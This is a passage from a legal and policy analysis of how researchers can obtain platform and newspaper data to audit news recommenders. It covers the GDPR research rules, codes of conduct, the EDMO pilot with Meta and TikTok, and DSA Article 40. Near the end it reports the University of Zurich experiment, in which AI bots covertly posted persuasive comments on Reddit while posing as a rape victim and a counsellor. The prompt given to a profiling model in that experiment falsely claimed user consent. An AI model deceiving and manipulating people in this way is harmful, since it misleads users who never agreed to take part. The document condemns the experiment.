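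Telling people about a study can change how they behave in a live experiment, but it cannot change the past reading recorded in old logs. However, readers can object to research on their data unless a task in the public interest requires it, and the sample could be skewed if those who object are mostly on one side of politics.

#### Safeguards

Article 89 GDPR makes the special rules for research conditional on safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if it will answer their question, and coded data if it won't. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary.

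Anonymous totals would show how much hard news the recommender puts at the top of the page, but not whether two readers with different histories get different stories. The team needs individual histories to test that, and the Netflix case shows that removing names gives little protection.

The usual compromise is a secure processing environment, where researchers log in to a protected server, run their analysis and take away only totals. The EDPB describes such a system for school records, in which researchers also sign confidentiality agreements and need ethical approval to see sensitive data. A newspaper that shares sensitive data on a large scale must first carry out a formal risk assessment.

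The GDPR lets firms keep data longer for research than they otherwise could. A newspaper could keep its logs for later studies of news recommendation, but it could not justify keeping them for research in general. If it shares the logs with a university outside the European Economic Area, it must also follow the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad.

### How a code of conduct works

An association that represents a category of controllers can draft a code. For news data, a publishers' association and a body representing universities are the obvious candidates. The association submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which approves it if it complies with the GDPR and contains enough safeguards. If the code covers data use in several countries, the EDPB must give an opinion first. The European Commission can then make an approved code valid throughout the EU.

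The code must also provide for monitoring by an independent body accredited by the data protection authority. This body checks whether members follow the rules, handles complaints, and can suspend or expel members who break them. The requirement does not apply to public bodies, and many European universities are public. Unless the drafters found another solution, the newspaper would have an outside monitor and the university might not.

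An approved code binds only the organisations that sign up to it, so Bernstein and colleagues overstate its reach when they call it "a binding governance instrument for the domain it covers". It also has limited effect on claims against a newspaper.

| Who acts against the newspaper | Effect of following an approved code |
|---|---|
| Authority deciding whether the newspaper broke the GDPR | Evidence of compliance, though the authority can still find a breach |
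| Authority setting a fine | A factor that the authority must consider |
| Reader seeking damages | Possibly useful evidence, but no bar to the claim |
| News agency whose articles were in the data | None |
| Business partner whose secrets were in the data | None |

A good code could still make a large practical difference by specifying how many months of reading history an audit may use, who emails the readers and what happens to the records of those who object. The newspaper's lawyer could then check a project against an approved list. Without a code, the lawyer has to decide these questions alone, and refusing is the easiest way to avoid a mistake.

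### The European Digital Media Observatory's draft code

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, tried to write such a code for platforms. In 2021 it gave the job to a working group of 12 people from universities, civil society and technology companies. The group published its draft in May 2022, and EDMO (2022) said the relevant data protection authorities would approve it after more consultation "in the coming weeks".

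Under the draft code, researchers grade a project as low, medium or high risk based on whether users would expect researchers to have the data and how badly the project could affect users' rights. The grade determines the safeguards. For a medium-risk project, the code recommends limited access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the researchers' software request data from the platform. A secure processing environment would protect the data better but restrict the analysis.

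#### The pilot with Meta and TikTok

In October 2023 EDMO began testing the draft in a pilot with Meta and TikTok (Tromble and de Vreese, 2024, *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot*). Rebekah Tromble, who had chaired the working group, and Claes de Vreese, an organiser of the Dagstuhl workshop, designed the pilot as a rehearsal for compulsory access under the DSA. It also tested voluntary sharing, because the companies took part voluntarily and agreed in advance what they would supply.

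The researchers came from the Institut Mines-Télécom in France and the University of Amsterdam. Platform regulators and data protection authorities from France, the Netherlands and Ireland also took part. CASD, a French data centre that already gave researchers secure remote access to sensitive data, was to hold both datasets.

Meta offered records showing which Facebook posts with links to outside websites each person had seen and how they had responded. These records are close to what a news auditor needs, because they cover exposure as well as clicks. TikTok offered records of users' complaints about content and what the company did about them. Both companies replaced user IDs with random codes and gave ages only in ten-year bands.

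The researchers applied to the French and Dutch regulators. A scholar standing in for an independent review body then collected expert opinions on data protection, ethics and scientific merit. These steps went well. The Irish regulator was supposed to complete the process by issuing a mock order to each company, but it never did because of staff changes and other delays.

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
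| Contract with the researchers | Not required | Required |
| Period of access offered | 30 days at first, then 90 | 365 days |
| Did the researchers get the data? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | They ran out of time, and some data seemed to be missing | At least one researcher would not sign the contract |

#### What held up the data

TikTok started from EDMO's model contract, but the two sides argued over security duties, responsibility for data breaches, and what researchers must do if their analysis revealed sensitive facts about users. These disputes were mostly about who would bear the legal risk. In the end, a researcher rather than the company found the risk unacceptable. A contract can reassure a firm by moving its liability to the university.

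Meta avoided that dispute by relying on CASD's standard agreements with universities. But it refused to show the researchers its own contract with CASD, so they could not rule out hidden limits on their work. It also said its 2019 settlement with the FTC allowed only 30 days of access. The organisers, who knew of the FTC's 2021 letter to Facebook about good-faith research, objected. Meta then conceded that the settlement did not set a 30-day limit, and agreed to 90 days.

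The researchers also struggled to assess the risk to users, because they had to do so before the companies had prepared the data. They knew which variables to expect but not how many people the datasets would cover. Participants called this the "chicken and egg dilemma". The researchers could not help users exercise their GDPR rights either, because only the platforms could link the random codes to people.

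The pilot gives the Dagstuhl argument some support. Two companies were willing to share data and had a draft code and help from regulators in three countries, yet a dispute over contract terms still kept the researchers from getting TikTok's data. But Meta's 30-day limit shows that a firm may blame the law for a restriction it has chosen itself. A code could settle genuine legal doubt, but it would not persuade a company that doesn't want an audit.

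Tromble and de Vreese still called the code a draft in December 2024, two and a half years after its publication. No authority appears to have approved it since, or to have approved a similar code for news publishers. A code can cover research and still be approved, as in 2024, when the French data protection authority approved one for companies that help to run clinical trials.

### The Digital Omnibus

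The GDPR gives research special treatment, but none of its articles define the term. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several EU digital laws. Under the proposed text, quoted in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to "contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways", aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

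A university audit would meet this definition. The dispute in the European Parliament is about research with a commercial side, which could include an audit that a newspaper runs with its own data scientists. The two members responsible for the bill kept most of the Commission's definition in their joint draft report in June 2026, but they have since proposed rival versions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's broad definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit research to independent work in the public interest and drop the sentence on commercial interests.

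Stephen Wyber of Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers and libraries, points out that the definition could also influence the EU's planned copyright exception for research. If so, a narrow definition could hinder auditors both in obtaining readers' data and in copying the articles.

The member states' compromise text of June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), stresses independence from undue pressure and requires controllers to justify case by case why their work counts as research. It also weakens a sentence that would have helped firms. The Commission had written that research "pursues a legitimate interest", but the June text says only that research may be necessary for one. It does suggest that codes of conduct under Article 40 GDPR could explain how to replace names with codes effectively, something newspapers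 would especially like to know.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October. The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Final negotiations with the Parliament had apparently not begun by 27 November, when Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* described them as "upcoming". Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, wants the definition to include studies that repeat earlier work. That would help auditors, who need to rerun the same test whenever a firm changes its recommender. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until the bill passes, the newspaper has to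 work with the current GDPR and the EDPB's guidance.

### Is the newspaper safe?

A newspaper that does all this has a strong defence but not immunity. An authority could still decide that the readers' interests outweighed the research, or that the national law on sensitive data did not cover the transfer. Breaches of these rules carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A newspaper that documented its reasons and followed an approved code would probably face something much milder, such as a reprimand or an order to change the project.

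Damages could be the larger risk. Readers can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR harms them, and the Court of Justice has ruled that the harm need not be serious. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for someone whose only harm was losing control of their data. If all 200,000 subscribers won that amount, the newspaper would owe €20 million. They would first have to show that the newspaper had broken the law, so careful compliance protects it here too. But it might have to prove its compliance in court.

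If the university later leaks the log, who is liable depends on how it and the newspaper organised the project. If the university is the sole controller of its copy, it is responsible for keeping that copy secure, though readers could still argue that the newspaper should never have trusted it with the log. If the two are joint controllers, the newspaper is worse off, because a reader could recover full compensation from it, and it would then have to reclaim the university's share.

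Even if the newspaper follows the GDPR, it can still face copyright or confidentiality claims. For articles it licenses rather than owns, it can avoid a copyright claim by giving the university only headlines and web addresses. The university can then copy the articles itself under the EU's text-mining exception, as long as it does so before the links stop working. To avoid a confidentiality claim, the newspaper would have to remove its partners' confidential terms from the log or ask the partners for permission to share them.

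The American PATA bill would bar claims against platforms that arise solely from releasing data under its programme. European law gives no equivalent protection to a newspaper that chooses to share its log, and a lawful transfer would not excuse any improper conduct by the newspaper that the log revealed.

A cautious newspaper could share anonymous totals for all its readers, and individual histories only for those who give explicit consent. That would remove most of the risk from the transfer, but readers who agree to let a university study their politics might not be typical.

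## Compelling large platforms to open their data

Large platforms have been making their data harder to get, as Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in *If at first you don’t succeed*. X charges researchers heavily to collect posts through its API, Meta has shut CrowdTangle, and TikTok's research API returns incomplete data. Protecting platforms from liability for sharing data would probably have changed none of this, because a company that wants to keep its data private can still refuse to share it.

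A company that wants to cooperate may also be better off if the law requires all large platforms to share their data. If it shares voluntarily, it risks unflattering findings that its rivals avoid by sharing nothing. A shared legal duty removes this disadvantage. It also stops the company from choosing who studies it, which makes favourable findings easier to believe.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to open their data to researchers. It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it leaves out newspapers. About 25 services had this status by September 2026, including the main social networks, Google and Bing, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The European Commission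 can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two access rights. Paragraph 12 covers publicly visible data, such as posts and their share counts. Paragraphs 4 to 11 cover data that the platform does not publish, such as its impression log.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Internal data (paragraphs 4 to 11) |
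|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities, non-profits and elsewhere | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | Research on those risks and on the platform's measures against them |
| Time allowed | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |
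| Must researchers publish? | No | Yes, free of charge |

For both kinds of data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs. Disclosing a commercial interest is not enough to meet the independence condition, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A university team paid by a rival platform to do the audit would therefore probably not qualify, even if it disclosed the payment.

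"Research organisation" has the same meaning here as in the Copyright Directive, and the Irish regulator accepts that it may include a civil-society group that does scientific research to support its public-interest mission. A freelance journalist who is not affiliated with a research organisation cannot get internal data but can apply for public data. Applicants do not have to be based in the EU.

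The limit to systemic risks is the condition that most affects the design of a news audit. European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the risks that researchers may study:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental wellbeing.

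A study of whether a feed buries election news would fit easily under civic discourse, but a study of whether readers would be happier with more foreign news probably would not. Researchers do not have to prove beforehand that a feed does harm, because their work only has to contribute to detecting or understanding a risk. They can also test remedies. If a platform says it has changed its ranking to promote reliable election news, a team could ask for the records that show whether readers saw more of it.

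### From application to data

The detailed procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act because the Commission made it under a power that the DSA delegates to it. It took effect on 29 October 2025 and works as follows:

1. The lead researcher applies through an online portal. The application must prove each person's affiliation, disclose the funding, describe the data, explain why the project needs it and set out how the team will protect it.
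2. The team can file with the regulator in its own country, which gives an initial opinion and forwards the application. It can also file directly with the regulator in the platform's EU home country, which for most of these platforms is Ireland.
3. The home-country regulator decides within 80 working days, or explains the delay and gives a new date.
4. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request. This is an order specifying the data, the dates on which access begins and ends, and how the researchers will get it.
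5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to answer.
6. If the platform disagrees with the answer, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides have 20 working days to start it and up to 40 more to finish.
7. The platform gives the researchers access and notifies the regulator within three working days.

If everyone takes the maximum time, nearly eight months pass between the application and the end of mediation. This may be acceptable for a study of old records, but it's too slow for researchers who want to expose a problem during an election campaign. The delegated act also doesn't require platforms to keep records in case a researcher asks for them, so a platform may have deleted the logs by the time a request arrives.

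A vetted researcher, meaning one the regulator has approved, gets access for one project only, and a study of three platforms needs three applications. The Coimisiún na Meán guide has no procedure for adding a colleague or extending the access period, so the team must apply again to do either. The researchers cannot share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including academic reviewers. Another university that wants to check the findings must apply separately, as must a team that wants to repeat its test after the platform changes its recommender.

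The regulator decides how the researchers get the data. It can order the platform to send them files or require them to work in a secure processing environment. The operator of that environment must give them enough computing power for the project. The platform may not restrict what software they use or make them delete data unless the reasoned request includes that condition.

These rules deal with some of the problems in the European Digital Media Observatory's pilot. The regulator sets the dates, so a platform cannot limit researchers to 30 days, as Meta first tried to do. The regulator may still consider proposed contract terms, but a platform cannot add its own conditions on how researchers use personal data.

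### Objections over security and trade secrets

A platform can ask the regulator to change a request on only two grounds. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.

When a platform claims that sharing data would create a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the platform has backed up the claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how much the planned access conditions already reduce the risk. According to the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations may change how a platform provides data but do not automatically justify a refusal.

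Suppose researchers ask for the weights in a video app's ranking formula, which determine how much a like, a share or a long viewing time counts. The company could reasonably argue that spammers and competitors would exploit a leak. The regulator could respond by letting the researchers inspect the weights on a protected server, and the company would then have to explain why that protection was not enough.

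Protection is harder when the published findings would themselves expose the recommender's formula. A secure server does not prevent this, and the delegated act, unlike the American PATA bill, does not provide for review before publication. The regulator would have to address this in the conditions it attaches to access.

Mediation gives the platform another chance to negotiate but no veto. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. The platform pays all the costs. The lead researcher can join only if the regulator invites them.

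The platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, advises that a platform may need to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives if it thinks the researcher has no right to any data, because Irish deadlines are short. Once the regulator has issued the request, though, Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* requires the platform to give access.

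### Which recommender data auditors can request

The delegated act's preamble gives examples of data that researchers may request, and they match a news auditor's needs closely.

| What the auditor wants to know | Examples in the preamble |
|---|---|
| Which stories the feed showed each reader | Individual users' histories of exposure to content |
| How readers responded | Individual histories of engagement; comments and other interactions |
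| Why two readers got different stories | Profile information; data used to personalise recommendations |
| What a change to the ranking did | Results of tests on new features, including A/B tests |

A history of exposure for each user is effectively an impression log. In an A/B test, the platform gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares the results. Platforms run these tests constantly, but an outside auditor cannot run one on a platform's real readers.

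Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues don't list. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* groups its examples under four risks, including "civic discourse and electoral processes", where a news audit fits most naturally. TikTok suggests delivering data through its own secure environment or through Dropbox, but the Irish regulator makes the final choice.

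The catalogues give researchers limited help. Bruns reports that Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, and said that applicants have to imagine what records a platform might hold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried to make applying easier for recommender systems researchers with a tutorial, *Data Access for Recommender Systems Research* (2026), which covers the legal definitions and the main steps in an application.

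An auditor who requests data that is also available elsewhere has to justify the request, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable or in an unusable format. A team that could use a browser extension to record what volunteers see should therefore explain why those recordings would not be enough to answer its research question. It could point out that volunteers are unlikely to be typical readers.

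Under Article 40(3) DSA, a platform must explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender if the Commission or the regulator in its home country asks. Researchers cannot demand this explanation, but vetted researchers get data, along with the documents needed to understand it, such as a codebook that defines each variable.

### How a legal duty protects the platform

A newspaper that voluntarily shares its impression log has to show under the GDPR that the research outweighs its readers' interests. A platform that receives a reasoned request has a much simpler justification, because Article 6 GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it. According to the preamble to the delegated act, Article 40(4) DSA creates such an obligation for all the processing needed to supply the requested data.

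The duty also makes it easier for the platform to disclose sensitive data. According to the preamble, the delegated act is itself a law that permits the disclosure, on grounds of substantial public interest. The newspaper would have to find another law that permits it or ask for explicit consent.

Users also have less power to stop the transfer. The GDPR's general right to object applies when a company relies on legitimate interest or the public interest, but not when it relies on a legal obligation. So readers on one side of politics cannot skew the sample by objecting to the platform's disclosure. They may still have a right to object to the university's use of their data, because the university needs its own legal basis.

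The EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU law requires it, so an advertiser or other business partner would struggle to sue a platform for disclosing trade secrets on the regulator's orders.

This protection has not been fully tested. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but does not bind them as its articles do, and data protection authorities can still examine a transfer that the DSA regulator has ordered. They have not yet published joint guidance on the question. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, do not cover Article 40 DSA. Commenters on the draft noticed the gap, and the EDPB (2026) replied that it would deal with researcher access separately.

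In the guidelines, the EDPB does accept the same reasoning for a different duty, the Article 28 DSA requirement that platforms protect minors. It agrees that this duty can count as a legal obligation under the GDPR if the use of data is necessary and proportionate, which the platform has to demonstrate. This should be fairly easy for a company that sends exactly what the regulator ordered, because the regulator has already considered whether the research needs the data. The company would have to justify any extra data, such as another six months of records, in some other way.

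The guidelines could also affect what an auditor finds in the logs. Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and an auditor might want to compare it with the personalised one. But the EDPB thinks a platform should stop collecting data to profile people while they use the unprofiled feed, so the auditor may know much less about those readers.

### The first year of applications

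Goanta, Iamnitchi and a third colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably return, and for internal data such as reports of offending content and the company's enforcement guidelines.

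They filed with the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven grounds:

- The team had not proved its members' research status.
- It had said too little about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It had not justified the data and the period it asked for.
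- It had not explained what it could publish without exposing personal data.

Two of the applicants had taken part in an earlier pilot on Article 40 DSA, and the team had prepared its security plan to the standard that had won it research grants. The applicants worked full-time at universities but failed to prove their status because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the rejection. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure for the whole university and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

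A large university can follow that advice more easily than a small non-profit can. Following it also makes an audit expensive before the researchers know whether they will get any data. But the earlier applicants applied before the Irish regulator published its main guidance, so later applicants should be able to avoid some of their mistakes.

Others have had little more success. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that nobody had obtained access but that the process was improving. By mid-September regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns.

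The normal 80 working days had run out for all 49 of those applications by the second week of September. Every applicant should by then have had a decision or a notice of delay, so a slow start no longer seems a sufficient explanation. The regulators may be right to be strict, since a leak of millions of reading histories would be very serious. Even so, researchers obtained no internal data under this right of access in almost a year.

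So no platform has yet had to defend a trade-secret objection to one of these requests. The delays so far have come from the vetting, and nobody knows how much further delay the platforms will add.

### Public data and the decision against X

Researchers have had more success with public data, though this depends heavily on the platform. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin runs a tracker where researchers report the outcomes of their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) says that, of the reported applications, X rejected about three-quarters of those it received, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Researchers choose whether to report, so the figures may not represent all applications, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

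Even when a platform approves an application, its data may be incomplete or unreliable. Researchers have repeatedly found such problems, partly by comparing the platforms' datasets with data they had scraped. Some platforms also ask for information that Article 40 DSA does not require, or reject applications for reasons it does not allow. The application forms also influence what researchers say they will study.

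A researcher whose request is refused can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that the Commission uses complaints to look for systematic breaches and does not rule on individual cases. In June 2025, AliExpress made binding commitments to the Commission that included access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access.

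The case against X went furthest. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, which concerned researchers' access to public data, X's paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

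X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on transparency and researcher access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), which gives it until mid-January 2027. Until then, researchers cannot judge whether the fine has changed much.

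Meta settled part of its case with the European Commission on 30 November 2026. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes binding commitments on how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. It does not mention researcher access, so that part of the case appears to remain open. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on researchers' access to TikTok's data either.

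### Does Article 40 DSA protect scraping?

The decision against X is the best support that European researchers have for scraping a large platform. It means the Commission does not think a company can satisfy paragraph 12 by offering an API and forbidding every other method. Under the DSA's preamble, too, platforms "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using publicly accessible data. If X sued a German university for breach of contract, the university could argue that a ban on scraping conflicts with the DSA.

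This argument matters even to researchers with official access. If a platform could supply data through its API and ban scraping, nobody outside the company could check whether the API left anything out.

Still, it is more a good defence to a lawsuit than a safe harbour. Article 40 DSA has no equivalent of the Copyright Directive's rule against contract terms that forbid mining. Nobody certifies in advance that a researcher qualifies for public data, so a team that starts scraping without the platform's approval may have to prove its eligibility after the platform has sued. The General Court could also reject the Commission's interpretation.

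Paragraph 12 may also be hard to apply to recommender audits, because it covers only data that is "publicly accessible" on the platform. A news article that X recommends to a test account may be public, but only someone logged in to that account can see that X ranked it third in the feed. X could argue that the ranking is internal data, which researchers can get only through a regulator. The 2025 American amendment avoids this dispute by expressly covering what a platform recommends to a research account. It also permits researchers to create such accounts. European law has no similar permission, so researchers who use false names are still at risk.

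AlgorithmWatch would have a stronger position today than when it ended its Instagram project in 2021. It could claim to be an eligible non-profit studying a systemic risk, and a ban by Instagram might expose Meta to a fine. But the order of posts in its volunteers' feeds may not be public data. AlgorithmWatch would also still have to answer Meta's complaint under the GDPR, because Article 40 DSA does not exempt researchers from data protection law.

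In the EU, a platform that blocks researchers' accounts or internet addresses may be breaking the law. The American proposals would give researchers immunity from lawsuits, but platforms would remain free to block them. However, the Commission took almost two years to go from opening its case against X to a decision, so its enforcement would come too late for an audit that a platform interrupts a month before an election.

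The DSA also doesn't govern lawsuits outside the EU. X could sue an American university for breach of contract in a Texas court, where the judge might give little weight to a European regulator's view of X's terms.

### The UK's power to create a scheme

The United Kingdom, which left the EU before the DSA existed, has taken a more gradual approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers. In July 2025 Ofcom, the online safety regulator, set out three ways to improve access. The government could clarify the existing law, impose new duties enforced by a regulator, or have an independent intermediary manage access.

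An intermediary could vet a team once and then handle its requests to several platforms, so the team would not have to make the separate applications that the EU requires. The British power covers only research into online safety, though, so a study of whether a feed favours left-wing or right-wing newspapers may not qualify. The Act also gives researchers no right to data until the government makes the regulations.

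## The case for leaving access to contract and consent

Opponents of immunities and access rights would let researchers ask for data and let companies and readers refuse. Their best-known evidence is two old scandals in which data meant for research reached people who should not have had it.

### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app that paid people a small sum to take a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, according to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of 50 million Facebook profiles*. The app used an early version of Facebook's developer interface, which also gave it data about its users' friends. The FTC alleged that the app promised not to download users' names "or any other identifiable information". The app then took the Facebook IDs of at least 250,000 users, along with the IDs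 and names of 50 to 65 million of their friends. These friends, roughly 200 for each user, had not agreed to this. Facebook later put the total at 87 million people.

Accounts differ on whether Kogan presented this as research. The University of Cambridge (2018) said he had built the app for academic work. It also said that, by his account, he changed the app's terms when his company took it over and made clear that the new project was commercial. Privacy International reports that users were told the data was for academic research. If so, people gave up their data partly because they trusted a university, and a law that favours research would give dishonest people another reason to claim to be doing research.

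But Kogan didn't need a research exemption, because he had access by contract. Facebook let him collect the data through its interface under policies that prohibited him from selling it, and Cambridge Analytica still obtained it.

He would also have failed the conditions of the safe harbour that the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed to Facebook in 2018. The proposal, quoted in Techdirt's *Facebook Asked To Change Terms Of Service To Protect Journalists*, would have required researchers to store data securely and forbidden them to sell it, license it or pass it to a data aggregator. Projects designed for targeted advertising would not have qualified. Facebook considered the idea for months, then rejected it, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of scraping and test accounts from bad-faith ones.

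Facebook had a point, because under the version of the safe harbour that the Knight First Amendment Institute later drafted for Congress, researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and a court checks only if somebody sues. By then a dishonest researcher may have sold the data. Article 40 DSA deals with this better for internal data, because a regulator vets the team before it receives anything. Kogan failed a similar check in 2015, when his university refused him ethical approval to use the company's data in academic research. He was reapplying when Facebook asked for the data to be deleted.

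### The AOL search logs

In 2006 the internet company AOL replaced its customers' account names with numbers and posted their search records on a public website, hoping to help academic researchers. The release contained 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, made between March and May of that year, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006).

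That averages about 32 queries per account, but some people had searched far more. User 4417749 had made hundreds of searches, including ones for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes in a nearby subdivision and for several people with the surname Arnold. The New York Times traced them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also looked up "numb fingers" and her friends' medical complaints. FindLaw reported that other people combing the data claimed to have found more than 100 Social Security numbers and dozens, perhaps hundreds, of credit card numbers. AOL apologised and took the data down, but could not recall the copies people had already made.

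A news app's impression log can identify people, even though readers mostly click rather than type and so are unlikely to leave credit card numbers in it. Few readers will open every story about the same village council, school and rare disease, and a neighbour might guess who does.

AOL's mistake was to give the records to everyone. A secure processing environment would have let approved researchers analyse them without taking copies away. These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a researcher could still recognise somebody in the records, and a hacker who got in could steal them all. But AOL published the records voluntarily, without asking Thelma Arnold, so leaving the decision to the company did not protect her.

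### The Reddit experiment

On 26 April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members. To test how persuasive AI could be, the researchers used bots to post 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder, without telling anyone that software had written them.

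Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the bots more convincing, the researchers had another AI model read people's past posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The instructions to that model, reprinted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

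The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

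Even people who campaign for researchers' access to platforms condemned the study. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, that "there is no question: this experiment was unethical". The Coalition argued that transparency rules, such as those in Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, could protect the public from unethical experiments while supporting useful ones.

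The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 draft immunity would not have stopped Reddit from suing the Zurich team, though opponents of immunity can fairly raise the question. The draft bars claims over "collecting" information, which does not include posting comments. It also requires anyone who uses research accounts to take reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users, and the Zurich team misled them by design.

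The amendment that Senator Coons drafted in 2025 is less strict, because it leaves the duty not to mislead people to later regulations. But it too protects only collection, so Reddit could still have sued over the comments. It is harder to say whether Reddit could have sued over the automated reading of members' old posts, which were public. To protect such collection, the amendment requires researchers to use the information solely to inform the public. Reddit could have argued that the team used it to manipulate people, and the team could have answered that the whole experiment was meant to inform the public about manipulation. A court would probably side with Reddit, but the drafters could avoid this dispute by excluding experiments on people who haven't consented.

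Excluding test accounts that interact with other users from the safe harbour would hinder news auditors very little. Their test accounts deceive the platform about who is reading, but they don't need to talk to anybody. Following newspapers and clicking on stories hardly affects other users, while sending friend requests or joining debates may mislead real people.

### Research copies and commercial AI

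Publishers worry more about where researchers' copies of their articles end up than about fake accounts. In its June 2026 *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright*, News Media Europe, whose members represent more than 2,700 news brands, asked the European Commission not to broaden Article 3 of the Copyright Directive, the EU's text and data mining exception for research organisations. It said AI companies could use universities and libraries to get articles without paying.

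Its main example comes from Estonia. According to News Media Europe, the state-run Estonian Language Institute built a collection of about 4 billion words of text without publishers' permission, released it publicly and sent it directly to several recipients, including Meta. The institute and Estonian universities are now pressing the national library for the copies that publishers must deposit there by law. They intend to make the results, including language models, freely available. AI companies would then have little reason to buy licences from publishers, since they could get the same material free.

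The Hamburg appeal court's ruling for LAION gives this fear some support, because the court accepted the dataset as research even though AI companies could use it.

Defenders of the exception can answer that Article 3 permits copying for research but not handing whole articles to Meta. If News Media Europe's account is right, the Estonian institute went beyond the exception, and narrowing the exception would mainly restrict universities that already comply with it. Publishers may reply that a lawsuit is little use once a company has trained its model. That is a good reason to control what happens to the copies, as the American text-mining exemption does by limiting AI training and sharing.

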